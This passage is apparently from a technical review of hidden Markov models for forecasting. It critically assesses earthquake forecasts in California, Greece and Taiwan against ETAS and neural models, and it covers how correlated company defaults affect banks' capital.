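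The five-day forecasts are not independent, because neighbouring periods share four of their five days and one earthquake can count as a success for up to five forecasts. Treating them as independent would make the gap 2.6 standard errors. If five overlapping forecasts carry about as much information as one, the gap is again less than 1.2 standard errors. The forecasts hardly differ from one another at longer horizons, with all the 30-day ones between 76% and 84% and all the 100-day ones about 99%.

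Under the fitted model, even a forecaster who always knew whether the current wait was short or long would improve on the base rate's one-day Brier score by only about 2%, because short waits take up so little time. A real forecaster usually learns that a flurry has begun when it is almost over. The two-group comparison may also hide some skill, since the high group mixes a few forecasts near 20% with many near 6%. Most of that group is probably days just after a single earthquake, when the forecast is only slightly above its minimum.

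In 2007, Ebel and colleagues proposed raising the regional rate for four days after any mainshock, by an amount taken directly from past waiting times, and then returning it to normal. This forecast is close to an observed Markov model and is a natural reference, but Chambers and colleagues don't compare their HMM with it.

### East, west, north and south

The 2007 paper also outlined an HMM that included earthquake locations. It had eight states, two for each quadrant of California, one with a shorter average wait and one with a longer. The average waits ranged from 2.1 to 29.9 days. Ebel and colleagues planned to submit the model's daily forecasts to the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project, set up to test competing forecasts for California prospectively. The later study reports only retrospective forecasts, from a simpler model with two regions.

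The line between these regions, East and West, roughly follows the San Andreas Fault. Each region has a short and a long state, and each state also has a probability that the next earthquake falls in the East. Chambers and colleagues again fitted the model to 1932–1964 and split its 9,693 one-day forecasts into two groups for each region:

| Region | Group | Average forecast | Earthquake followed |
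|---|---|---|---|
| East | Lowest 9,000 | 2.87% | 2.58% |
| East | Highest 693 | 4.29% | 4.04% |
| West | Lowest 9,000 | 1.82% | 2.30% |
| West | Highest 693 | 3.42% | 2.60% |

They describe the fit as quite good. In the East, the gap between the groups is 2.3 standard errors on the same calculation as before, and in the West it is 0.5. The East result is the best sign of discrimination in the study, but it is weak evidence because it is one encouraging result among several comparisons. Calibration in the West is also poor, as the low forecasts there imply earthquakes on about 164 days, but there were 207, an excess of more than three standard errors.

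The model has 23 parameters, which is a lot for 601 earthquakes. Some estimated transition probabilities are exactly zero. For example, the long East state can never follow itself, which is hard to explain physically and may just reflect a shortage of data. The researchers also drew the regional boundaries using epicentres up to 2004, so a little information from the test period entered the design.

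The forecasts from a North/South version didn't match even the 1932–1964 earthquakes that the researchers had used to fit it, and they took it no further. They suggest that the East/West line works better because it follows a plate boundary. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing which model worked.

### When the earthquake rate changes

Between about 1964 and 1982, long gaps between mainshocks were much more common than before or after. Chambers and colleagues left this period out of both the fitting and the main test because the model assumes constant parameters. Their forecasts for the whole of 1964–2004 were too high in both groups.

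This failure is a better guide to practical use than the good calibration of 1982–2008. A forecaster could not have known in 1964 that a quiet period was starting, or in 1982 that it was over. The main test covers the years in which the old parameters happened to suit the region again, and the researchers identified those years by looking at the whole record.

Refitting the model to a moving window of recent data would help, but only slowly. With one mainshock about every 20 days, a window of 200 waits covers about eleven years, more than half the length of the quiet period. Another hidden state could represent low activity that lasts for decades, but the catalogue contains just one such period, so any estimate of the chance of entering or leaving that state would be little more than a guess.

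### A model with the aftershocks left in

Removing aftershocks makes the task harder, because they are the most predictable part of seismicity. It also gives the forecasts some benefit of hindsight. Suppose an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 comes two days before one of magnitude 6 in the same place. The cleaned catalogue omits the smaller one as a foreshock, but a forecaster that day would have taken it for a mainshock and raised the forecast. Even the daily forecasts that use only past waiting times therefore rely on labels that nobody could have assigned at the time.

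Orfanogiannaki, Vere-Jones and Harte, in *The Development of Earthquake Probability Forecasts from a Hidden Markov Model*, kept the aftershocks. They counted the daily earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 or more around Killini, in western Greece, from 1990 to 2004, and fitted an HMM with four states, each with its own Poisson rate:

| State | Earthquakes per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Average stay | Share of days |
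|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% | 213 days | 84% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 21% | 13 days | 14% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 83% | 2 days | 2% |
| 4 | 11.6 | almost 100% | 3 days | 0.2% |

The states in the western Nevada model differ far more than those in the southern California model. A forecaster who knew today's state could improve the Brier score for tomorrow by up to 11% over forecasting the base rate, compared with about 2% in the California model. Much of this extra predictability comes from knowing that aftershocks will continue. Once the region is quiet again, the forecasts change slowly. The model was almost certainly in its first state at the end of 2004, and its forecast chance of an earthquake rises from 6.3% for 1 January 2005 to 7.0% for 7 January, gradually approaching the base rate of 9.7%.

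### Self-exciting models

Seismologists usually describe clustering with a different kind of model, in which each earthquake directly raises the chance of more. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, or a self-exciting process. The standard version for earthquakes is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which Ogata introduced in 1988. Leaving out location, its rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

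λ(*t*) = μ + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *K* exp(α(*M<sub>i</sub>* − *M*<sub>0</sub>)) (*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>* + *c*)<sup>−*p*</sup>

The sum runs over all past earthquakes, with times *t<sub>i</sub>* and magnitudes *M<sub>i</sub>*, and *M*<sub>0</sub> is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. Each earthquake adds to the constant background rate μ, and larger earthquakes add more. The added rate fades as a power of the time elapsed, which matches more than a century of aftershock observations.

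In *Markov-modulated Hawkes process with stepwise decay*, Wang, Bebbington and Harte (2010) fitted ETAS to earthquakes around Landers in southern California, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck in 1992. By their estimates, one extra unit of magnitude multiplies the number of triggered earthquakes by about five. After ten days, an earthquake's contribution to the earthquake rate is about a sixteenth of what it was after one day. The contribution then falls more and more slowly, so a large earthquake can raise the rate for years.

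Chambers' HMM doesn't include magnitude, so a magnitude 4 and a magnitude 7 earthquake change its forecast equally. ETAS does include magnitude, and it also represents triggering directly, which an HMM can't do. But in both models, the expected further wait for an earthquake grows during quiet periods. In ETAS, this happens because the rate falls between earthquakes.

Orfanogiannaki and colleagues compared their HMM with ETAS over about 500 days in 1994–95. The HMM gave better forecasts during the main burst of activity, which, unlike a typical aftershock sequence, didn't begin with its largest earthquake. But the result depends partly on how they turned ETAS into a daily forecast. In one version, ETAS could use earthquakes from the day it was forecasting, which gave it an unfair advantage. In the other, it used only earthquakes from before that day, but its parameters were tuned for continuous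 updating, and it did much worse. The researchers think a fair comparison would fall somewhere between the two. They had also fitted both models to the whole of 1990–2004, so the comparison measures fit and isn't an out-of-sample test.

### A hybrid

Hidden states and triggering can go into the same model. In the Markov-modulated Hawkes process of Wang and colleagues, a hidden Markov chain switches between states in continuous time, and each state has its own self-exciting process. The rate in state *i* is

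λ<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = μ<sub>*i*</sub> + ν<sub>*i*</sub> η<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(−η<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* − *t<sub>j</sub>*))

Here μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the background rate, ν<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of triggering and η<sub>*i*</sub> is how fast it fades. To keep the calculations manageable, Wang and colleagues update the sum only when an earthquake occurs and hold the rate constant in between. If every ν<sub>*i*</sub> is zero, the model becomes the Markov-modulated Poisson process described earlier. With a single state, it becomes a Hawkes process with this stepwise rate.

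They fitted the hybrid to 2,431 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more around Landers from 1976 to 2008:

| State | Share of time | Background rate per day | Triggering strength | Typical fading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 38 days |
| 2 | 3.2% | close to 0 | 0.55 | 2 days |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.2 hours |
| 4 | 0.01% | 154 | 1.00 | 8 minutes |

The first state is quiet, and the second and third cover different kinds of aftershock activity. Wang and colleagues link the fourth, which lasts about five minutes on average, to the largest earthquakes and their immediate aftermath. The model does not use magnitude, so switches between states have to represent what ETAS derives from the size of each earthquake.

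ETAS reaches almost the same log-likelihood with 5 parameters as the hybrid does with 24, and it has the better AIC and BIC. Wang and colleagues still prefer the hybrid because of a residual test. The test stretches time when the model's rate is high and compresses it when the rate is low. If the model is right, the earthquakes should then look like independent events at a constant rate. The hybrid passed, but ETAS failed, mainly because ETAS predicted too much activity in the relatively quiet periods between the largest earthquakes.

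That result is hard to accept as evidence about forecasting, because the researchers added states until the hybrid passed this test. They also calculated the hybrid's rate with smoothed state probabilities, which use later earthquakes as well as earlier ones, while the ETAS rate depends only on earlier earthquakes. They didn't test the hybrid on new data. The test does point to a weakness of ETAS, which cannot represent a lull below its usual background rate.

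### Prospective tests and neural rivals

ETAS has a far stronger forecasting record than any of these HMMs. Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it. Fully prospective tests have also compared it with other models. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing project, ran 27 models automatically in California from 2007 to 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that these models produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts, which the project could compare with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

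Bayona's first results, in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, show that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. Their forecasts of location performed better. Bayona suggests that the parameters controlling the forecast number of earthquakes may need regular updating. Chambers' model, which used fixed parameters, also forecast too many earthquakes after 1964.

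A newer model, UCERF3-ETAS, combines ETAS with a detailed model of California's faults. Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, found that it beat all the models in the project's database in most periods, but its forecasts were retrospective while the others were prospective.

The main new competing models are neural point processes, which use a neural network to learn from past events how the earthquake rate should change. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, tested five of them on Californian catalogues, and none outperformed ETAS overall. They also simulated each day 10,000 times with ETAS and with the two neural models that could simulate whole days, then checked whether the real number of earthquakes fell within the expected range. A perfect model would pass this test on about 95% of days. ETAS passed on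 88% to 96%, depending on the catalogue, and the better neural model for each catalogue passed on 69% to 88%. All three models did poorly on the days with the most earthquakes.

The networks came closest to ETAS, and sometimes beat it, when no large earthquake had happened recently. ETAS assumes a constant background rate at such times, while the networks could follow slow changes in that rate. They did worst after large earthquakes, probably because they had no information about magnitude. Several also used only the last 20 or so events.

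*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap between neural networks and ETAS by feeding the ETAS rate into a network along with the recent history. This hybrid had the best average score for the timing of earthquakes on all five Californian catalogues tested. Much of its advantage came from using small earthquakes as input, although it forecast only those of magnitude 3 or more. When the researchers removed most of the small earthquakes from an Italian sequence, ETAS was competitive again. The hybrid was no better at forecasting magnitudes, it did not forecast locations, and all its tests were retrospective.

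Another network, QuakeGen, was trained on routine earthquake catalogues and then forecast eight Californian aftershock sequences in a more detailed catalogue without retraining. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) reports that QuakeGen matched ETAS models tuned to each region. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, describes a network that performed about as well as ETAS and cut computing time by a factor of 1,000.

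Neither Stockman and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues included an HMM in their comparisons, so their results don't show how one would rank. A study of weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia supports part of the reasoning behind hidden states. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) divided the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains into large cells and looked for weeks with three or more earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or above in one cell. The test period had six such weeks, while the expected number under an ETAS model that used a Poisson distribution for each week's count was 0.72.

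A Poisson distribution assumes that the rate for the coming week is known exactly. Alim added one parameter to let the rate vary at random around the ETAS forecast, and the expected number of busy weeks rose to 4.45. A blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026 again rejected the Poisson forecasts and accepted most of those with the extra parameter. An HMM allows for an uncertain rate automatically, because its forecast averages over states with different rates. Alim's neural network had no significant advantage over a linear model with a separate baseline for each cell, and its small lead came from one cell in one week.

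## Electrical ground signals and earthquakes in Taiwan

A precursor series, another measurement that may change before earthquakes, could in principle give the early warning that the Californian HMM could not. In *Hidden-state modeling of a cross-section of geoelectric time series data*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for such a precursor in natural ground voltages. They inferred hidden states from seven years of electrical data at 20 stations in Taiwan, then checked whether earthquakes were more frequent in one state than in the other.

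Electrical ground signals could plausibly precede earthquakes, since rocks give off electrical signals when they crack in the laboratory. Orihara, Kamogawa and colleagues, in *A study for the quantitative and statistical evaluation of geoelectric potential changes*, credit a Greek group with decades of successful predictions from ground currents, but acknowledge that hardly anyone has verified the method elsewhere. Earthquake precursors often fail on new data, and Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiration from the Chi-Chi Earthquake*, give an example from Taiwan's weather agency. Between September 1999 and December 2002, anomalies in the upper atmosphere preceded 16 of 20 earthquakes above magnitude 6 by five days or less. In the agency's 2023 statistics, the match had fallen to about 30%.

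### GEMSTIP, the earlier alarm method

*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes GEMSTIP, an alarm method that some of the same researchers had already built for the same 20 stations. For each day, GEMSTIP computes the skewness of the voltages (how lopsided their distribution is) and their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). A day with unusually high values of these statistics counts as anomalous. If enough anomalous days fall within a set window, the method issues a short alarm after a set delay for a circular area around the station.

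Chen and colleagues tried hundreds of thousands of combinations of thresholds, windows and delays for each station and kept the ten best. Their score is 1 minus the share of space and time under alarm, minus the share of earthquakes missed. Random alarms score about 0. They then tested the chosen settings on later earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more:

| Training data up to | Test period | Earthquakes | Under alarm | Missed | Score |
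|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | July 2014 – June 2015 | 19 | 14% | 25% | 0.61 |
| March 2015 | April – June 2015 | 5 | 12% | 0% | 0.88 |
| March 2015 | April 2015 – March 2016 | 23 | 15% | 7% | 0.78 |
| December 2015 | January – December 2016 | 28 | 19% | 22% | 0.60 |

The scoring method counts every patch of ground equally, but more than 80% of Taiwan's earthquakes happen in the east. A permanent alarm over a small area with many earthquakes would therefore also score well, without any information about timing.

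Chen and colleagues also looked for the most informative frequencies and chose signals with periods between 56 seconds and 2.8 hours. They judged the frequencies partly by how well the alarms matched earthquakes from April to June 2015. Wen and colleagues use the same filter on data from 2012 to 2018, so some earthquakes in their test period had already influenced the choice of filter.

### From voltages to two states

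Wen and colleagues fitted a separate HMM to each station:

1. They cut the record into windows of between 29 minutes and six hours. For each window they computed the variance, skewness and kurtosis of the voltage, and the correlation between one change in voltage and the next. Two directions of measurement gave eight numbers per window.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted the windows into 30 to 80 groups with similar numbers. The group became the observation, so this is an HMM for categories.
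3. They ran Baum–Welch from 15 random starting points and kept the two-state model with the highest likelihood.
4. They assigned each window to the state with a smoothed probability above 0.5.

With 30 groups, the model has 60 parameters. A station can supply up to 128,000 windows, so these parameters are much easier to estimate than they would be from a short record of events.

The Baum–Welch algorithm used no earthquake data, so it could not shape the states to fit the earthquakes. But the states therefore represent whatever divides the electrical record most clearly. Groundwater, nearby machinery and the instruments themselves all affect the voltages, so the states could reflect any of these. The weather agency took over the network in February 2017 and has since replaced electrodes. If the new equipment changed the signal, an HMM could put the years before and after the change in different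 states.

The supplement to *Hidden-state modeling of a cross-section of geoelectric time series data* (Wen, 2022) plots how the four measures differ between the states. Correlation and variance differ consistently, but skewness and kurtosis hardly differ at some stations. The earlier GEMSTIP method relies entirely on skewness and kurtosis, so the HMM results do not clearly confirm it.

### Measuring the separation

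To compare the states with earthquakes, Wen and colleagues divided a map of Taiwan into 256 cells, each about 34 km by 38 km, and counted earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> be the number of earthquakes per day in a cell during each state. Their measure of skill, which they call discrimination power, is

*D* = | *F*<sub>1</sub> / (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>) − 0.5 |

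*D* is 0 if the rates are equal and 0.5 if every earthquake falls in the same state. For example, if one state covers a quarter of the time but contains half the earthquakes, its rate is three times that of the other state and *D* is 0.25. The researchers say values this high are not uncommon.

A high *D* can occur by chance, and a cell with only one earthquake always has the maximum value. Wen and colleagues therefore used each station's fitted transition matrix to simulate 400 state sequences unrelated to earthquakes. A cell passes if the real sequence has a higher *D* than at least 95% of the simulated ones.

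With 20 stations and 256 cells, there are 5,120 comparisons, so about 256 would pass by chance if every cell had enough earthquakes to test. To allow for this, the researchers added a second, overall test for each station. They calculated the share of all earthquakes that fell in cells that passed, then did the same for each simulated sequence. The station's "global confidence level" is the proportion of simulated sequences with a lower share than the real sequence.

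### Results by station and area

| Result | Stations |
|---|---|
| Global confidence above 0.95 | 19 of 20 |
| Global confidence above 0.99 | 15 of 20 |
| Poor confidence at every setting tried | LISH |
| High confidence at nearly every setting tried | YULI, WANL, ENAN, DABA |
| Passing cells contain more than about 20% of earthquakes | All except TOCH, LIOQ, PULI, HERM, LISH |

In the simulations, the passing cells usually contained about 5% of earthquakes or fewer.

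At LIOQ, in the south, the real sequence did better than 99.2% of the simulated ones in the station's own cell, and other cells with good results lie nearby. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the electrical information is local. But LIOQ is one of the two weakest stations in the global test, and some good results are for cells far from the station. The states at KAOH separate the 1,361 earthquakes well in the busiest cell, which is about 200 km away on the east coast near Hualien. GEMSTIP's best settings used an average range of only 50–60 km.

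The meaning of the states also varies by area, since at every station the state with more earthquakes in some cells has fewer in others. Because *D* ignores the direction of the difference, the researchers could choose which state was "active" in each cell after seeing its earthquakes. A forecaster would have to choose beforehand, and that choice might not hold in later years.

Wen's supplement also compares larger earthquakes in the busiest cell. The active state included most of those above magnitude 4.5 for KAOH and above magnitude 5 for ENAN. For HERM, the active state included more small earthquakes, but most of those above magnitude 5.1, which matter most to the public, occurred outside it.

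### Hindsight and timing

The test relies on hindsight. Wen and colleagues estimated the model's parameters, the k-means groups and the scaling of the measurements from all of 2012–2018, the same period on which they tested the states. They also used smoothed states, which draw on later electrical data. The smoothing probably does little harm, since the states often last for months and the filter gets up to 50 new observations a day. It would matter most around a switch between states, when a forecaster can't yet tell a lasting change from a brief fluctuation.

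A bigger problem is that the test counts earthquakes that happen during a state, not after it has been identified. Suppose that a large earthquake disturbs the groundwater, the voltages change, and hundreds of aftershocks follow. The new state would contain most of the earthquakes and get a high *D*, although it began after the mainshock and could not have been used to forecast it. The catalogue includes aftershocks, so this could happen often. Wen and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing each day's earthquakes with the state several days earlier.

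The researchers also chose the window length and number of groups separately for each station, by trying 28 combinations and keeping the one with the highest global confidence. If the states were useless and the 28 results independent, about 15 of the 20 stations would still reach 0.95 at their best setting, and about five would reach 0.99. In fact, 19 stations reached 0.95 and 15 reached 0.99. Chance would produce even fewer than the estimates above, because the settings are too similar for their results to be independent. The search therefore inflates the confidence values but doesn't fully account for how many stations reached these levels.

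### A weakness in the simulated comparison

A more likely explanation is that the simulated sequences come from a basic HMM, in which the chance of leaving a state is constant. Wen and colleagues report that in the real data, at most stations, an active state that has lasted a few weeks is unlikely to end until a few months have passed. The real sequences seem to combine long spells with brief fluctuations, which a single leaving probability can't reproduce.

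In a hypothetical case, a station spends half its time in each state, in blocks of a year or more, but about once a month it switches to the other state for a few hours. These brief switches reduce the average spell to about two weeks, so the simulated sequences switch about every two weeks. Half of a cell's earthquakes in this case belong to one three-month aftershock sequence, and the rest are spread evenly over the record.

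In the real sequence, the aftershocks almost certainly fall within one block. One state then contains about 75% of the earthquakes in 50% of the time, and *D* is 0.25. In most simulated sequences, the state changes several times during the aftershocks, so they are split more evenly between the states. Fewer than one in a hundred simulated sequences would reach a *D* of 0.25, so the cell passes easily even though the states are unrelated to earthquakes.

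The global test has the same weakness because it uses the same simulations. The results from the 20 stations are also not independent, since all the stations share one earthquake catalogue, and a few large aftershock sequences could affect the results at many of them.

A better comparison would shift the real state sequence in time by random amounts relative to the earthquake catalogue, which preserves both the long spells in one state and the clusters of earthquakes. Even this test would have little power at a station like DAHU, where one state can last almost three years, because a seven-year record contains too few such spells to tell a real link from a coincidence.

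### How useful the forecasts could be

Wen and colleagues do not turn the states into forecast probabilities, so they give no Brier score or reference forecast. The possible gain can be roughly estimated for a cell that has 12 earthquakes a year, spends equal time in each state, and has three times as high an earthquake rate in the active state as in the passive one. If earthquakes are independent within each state, the chance of at least one in a week is 29% in the active state and 11% in the passive one. A forecaster who always knew the state would have a Brier score about 5% better than one who always forecast the base rate.

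The researchers suggest modest uses for their model's hidden states, such as inspecting old buildings sooner or moving relief supplies, but say the states can't support evacuation alarms. A lasting threefold difference in risk, if real, would be valuable for the modest uses.

### The referees and the missing validation

*Manuscript Revision Note* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the referees' comments, which the journal published, along with the researchers' replies. One anonymous referee praised the work and asked only for a link to the supporting information, which was missing from the version under review. The other liked the statistical analysis but called the claims about medium- to long-term forecasting misleading. The researchers explained what time window, area and magnitudes a forecast would cover. The referee was satisfied and asked them to emphasize the work's novelty,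 so they added a sentence calling theirs the first study to show "with statistical confidence" that HMMs can forecast earthquakes.

Neither referee asked for an out-of-sample test. Wen and colleagues say in their conclusions that seven years of data are too short for a convincing number of validation periods. They argue that the results are still reliable because they hold across many settings. But every setting uses the same voltages and the same earthquakes, so a coincidence in the data would persist across them. Even a single split, with the states and their labels fixed on 2012–2015 and tested on 2016–2018, would have been informative. Chen and colleagues had tested GEMSTIP on later data even though their record was shorter.

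### Testing the states on new data

For a prospective test, the researchers would have to fix the groups, the parameters and the active state in each cell before the test begins. They would then run the filter on incoming data and publish a probability for each cell and period. The reference forecast should account for recent earthquakes, as ETAS does, because otherwise the electrical states could appear to predict aftershocks that could be expected from the earlier earthquakes alone. The test would also need rules for broken or replaced instruments. It would take years, since a station whose states last six months on average goes through only about 20 spells in a decade.

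A retrospective version would be much quicker. The network still had 20 stations at the end of 2023, and the code for the original study is public. Researchers could run the 2012–2018 models unchanged on everything recorded since, which should cover the magnitude 7.3 Hualien earthquake of 3 April 2024. National Taiwan Normal University's *Deep Aseismic Slip Identified as a Key Precursor to the 2024 Hualien* (2025) describes a different possible precursor to that earthquake, slow movement on a deep fault that began to speed up about three years earlier.

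Wen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were applying for funding for a validation study. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one, or an independent replication of the HMM. The nearest follow-up is *Regional applicability of quake forecasts using geoelectric statistical moments* (Chen, Hattori and Chen, 2022), which applies a version of GEMSTIP, without hidden states, to 26 years of data from Kakioka in Japan. Two of its three authors also worked on the Taiwan HMM. Chen, Hattori and Chen trained the method on four years at a time, forecast the fifth, and counted 14 of the 22 forecast years as successes. The average score was 0.49, on the same scale as the GEMSTIP table above. But the method could also adjust which earthquakes it forecast, with a minimum magnitude anywhere from 5 to 7 and a maximum distance from 50 to 200 km, so the target could change from year to year.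 Some years may have had only one or two earthquakes to predict.

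## Company defaults

A company defaults when it fails to make a payment on its debt. Defaults tend to come in waves, as they did in the United States around 1990, in 2000–2002 and during the financial crisis of 2007–08. A lender wants to forecast how many of its borrowers will default and which ones. An HMM with one risk state for the whole economy helps mainly to forecast how many.

### A risk state shared by many firms

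Giampieri, Davis and Crowder (2005), in *Analysis of default data using hidden Markov models*, assumed that all bonds in one sector and region share a hidden risk state. Santos (2015), in *Hidden Markov Models for Credit Risk*, sets out their model in detail. If *N<sub>t</sub>* companies are at risk in a period and the state is *i*, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(*X<sub>t</sub>* = *x*, given state *i*) = [*N<sub>t</sub>*! / (*x*! (*N<sub>t</sub>* − *x*)!)] *p<sub>i</sub><sup>x</sup>* (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N<sub>t</sub>*−*x*</sup>

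The default probability is *p* in the normal state and *kp* in the high-risk state, where *k* is greater than 1. Once the state is known, companies default independently of one another.

Santos traces the idea to a paradox in models where defaults spread like an infection. Two portfolios hold the same bonds, except that the second has one extra, whose issuer defaults. If defaults spread within a portfolio, the remaining bonds in the second portfolio become riskier than the identical bonds in the first, which makes no sense. The contradiction disappears if the default is evidence about a state that affects every company, whoever owns its bonds.

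Giampieri and colleagues applied the model to simulated defaults and then to a large database from the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). They estimated the parameters and decoded the most likely sequence of risk states. They also extended the model to include several independent hidden sequences, and used it to separate business-cycle risk from the risk specific to each sector. These results describe past defaults, and the estimates and forecasts below come from later work.

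### Why the hidden state matters for capital

Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 firms. In a normal year each has a 0.5% chance of default, and in a high-risk year 3%. One year in five is high-risk. The average is 10 defaults a year, the same as for independent firms with a constant 1% chance, but the spread is very different:

| | Independent firms | Shared hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 10 | 10 |
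| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Chance of 25 or more | less than 0.01% | 17% |
| 99th percentile | 18 | 39 |

Random variation within the states contributes 9.8 to the variance, about the same as the total for independent firms. The difference in default probability between the states contributes 1,000² × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.025² = 100.

Banks hold capital to absorb losses well above the average. If each default costs $1 million and a bank wants enough capital to cover its losses in 99 years out of 100, it needs $8 million beyond the average loss when firms are independent, but $29 million when they share a hidden state. Lending to more firms hardly reduces the relative risk when they share a hidden state. With 10,000 firms, the standard deviation only falls from 105% of the average to about 100%, compared with a fall from 31% to 10% when firms are independent.

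A good forecast of the state would therefore be valuable. If the bank knew which kind of year was coming, the 99th percentile would be 11 defaults in a normal year and 43 in a high-risk one. With so many firms, the present state is easy to infer, but it is hard to predict when the state will change. With the long-run shares of normal and high-risk years as prior probabilities, the probability that a year was high-risk is below 1% if it had 12 defaults and above 99% if it had 18.

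### Estimates from American defaults

Banachewicz and Lucas (2007), in *Quantile Forecasting for Credit Risk Management using possibly Mis-specified Hidden Markov Models*, fitted the binomial model to quarterly S&P data on American companies from 1981 to 2005:

| State | Default probability per quarter | Chance of leaving per quarter | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.22% | 9.8% | 10 quarters |
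| High | 0.69% | 16.0% | 6 quarters |

By these estimates, the high state covers 38% of quarters. If the present state is known to be high, the forecast default rate is 0.61% for the next quarter and 0.49% for the quarter a year from now. If it is known to be low, the forecasts are 0.27% and 0.34%. Knowing the present state therefore helps much more in forecasting the next quarter than in forecasting a year ahead, which matters more for capital planning.

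Santos replaced the binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution and fitted yearly S&P data for 1981–2000. The two states had very different default rates but almost no persistence. The chance of a high-risk year was 53% after a low-risk year and 57% after a high-risk one. One possible reason is that the states partly represent noise created when Santos rescaled the data as if every rating class had 1,000 companies. In a class that really had 100, one default would count as ten, so the series would vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows.

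Banachewicz, van der Vaart and Lucas (2008), in *Modeling portfolio defaults using Hidden Markov Models with covariates*, let outside variables change the transition matrix. They found that economic growth, stock returns and the gap between short- and long-term interest rates affected the chance of switching state, though not equally in every industry. The credit cycles of individual industries matched the general business cycle only weakly, which counts against using recessions as the risk state, as an observed Markov model might. Banachewicz and Lucas cite an earlier finding that defining regimes by economic growth or official recession dates substantially underestimates how much default rates vary from year to year.

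### Forecasting the default rate

Banachewicz and Lucas tested the model without covariates on the last six years of their data, refitting it each quarter and forecasting one, two and four quarters ahead. The test period included the 2000–2001 surge in defaults.

A three-state model's median forecast one quarter ahead followed the actual default rate closely, but the surge in mid-2001 reached the model's 95th percentile. At longer horizons the forecasts lagged and were too low during the worst years. One reason may be that, in the estimates for the full period, the chance of moving directly from the lowest state to the highest was zero, so a jump in defaults had to take at least two quarters.

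This is an out-of-sample test of the parameters, but not of the number of states, which the researchers chose using all 98 quarters. They also judged the forecasts from charts, without calculating a score or comparing them with a simple reference forecast. A forecast that repeated the last quarter's default rate would also follow a slow-moving series closely and miss sudden surges, so the test doesn't show that the HMM forecasts any better than that.

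### Frailty, a continuous hidden factor

The main alternative is a hidden factor that can take any value, instead of two or three states. Statisticians call it "frailty". Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, give company *i* the default rate

λ<sub>*it*</sub> = exp(*a* + *b* · *V<sub>t</sub>* + *c* · *U<sub>it</sub>* + *Y<sub>t</sub>* + *Z<sub>i</sub>*)

*V<sub>t</sub>* contains interest rates and market-wide stock returns. *U<sub>it</sub>* contains the company's recent stock return and its "distance to default", which compares its assets with its debts, allowing for how much the assets fluctuate. *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the frailty factor shared by all companies, and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is a hidden characteristic of each company. Because *Y<sub>t</sub>* depends on its previous value and on chance, it plays the same role as the hidden state in an HMM.

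The frailty factor stands for whatever the researchers did not measure. Duffie and colleagues give the example of Enron and WorldCom, whose defaults may have revealed accounting practices that other companies were also using. In data on 2,793 American companies from 1979 to 2004, they found that defaults stayed above the level expected from the measured variables for years at a time, such as 1986–1991, and below it in the mid-1990s. Frailty's rise from its lowest to its highest point multiplied the average default rate by about two or more.

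For the 1,813 companies active at the start of 1998, the model's forecast of defaults over five years had a 95th percentile of 216 and a 99th percentile of 265. The actual number was 195, near the 91st percentile. The same kind of model without the hidden factor, called frailty, gave a negligible chance of so many defaults. This is good evidence that leaving out frailty is dangerous, but it is only one outcome. It is also not a full out-of-sample test, because the researchers inferred the level of frailty from data available in 1998 but estimated the coefficients from the whole record.

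The choice between a few states and a continuous factor can have a large effect on capital. Banachewicz and Lucas simulated 1,000 records of 100 quarters from each kind of model, fitted both kinds to them, and forecast defaults over the following year. The table gives the average error in the 99th percentile:

| Process that produced the data | Two-state model | Three-state model | Continuous model |
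|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | −1% | −1% | +149% |
| Five states | −12% | −4% | +135% |
| Continuous factor | −56% | −35% | +4% |

If every default causes the same loss, these are also the percentage errors in the total loss a bank would prepare for. In the test on real defaults, the continuous model followed changes in the default rate better than the three-state model. But its 95th percentile was very high and, at longer horizons, kept rising after defaults had begun to fall. A bank that used this percentile to set its capital would have raised more when the risk was already falling.

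### Contagion

Defaults can also cluster through contagion, where one default causes another, for example when a bankrupt manufacturer leaves its suppliers unpaid. In *How corporate defaults are correlated*, Das, Duffie and colleagues found more clustering than measured risk factors could explain, but their test could not distinguish frailty from contagion.

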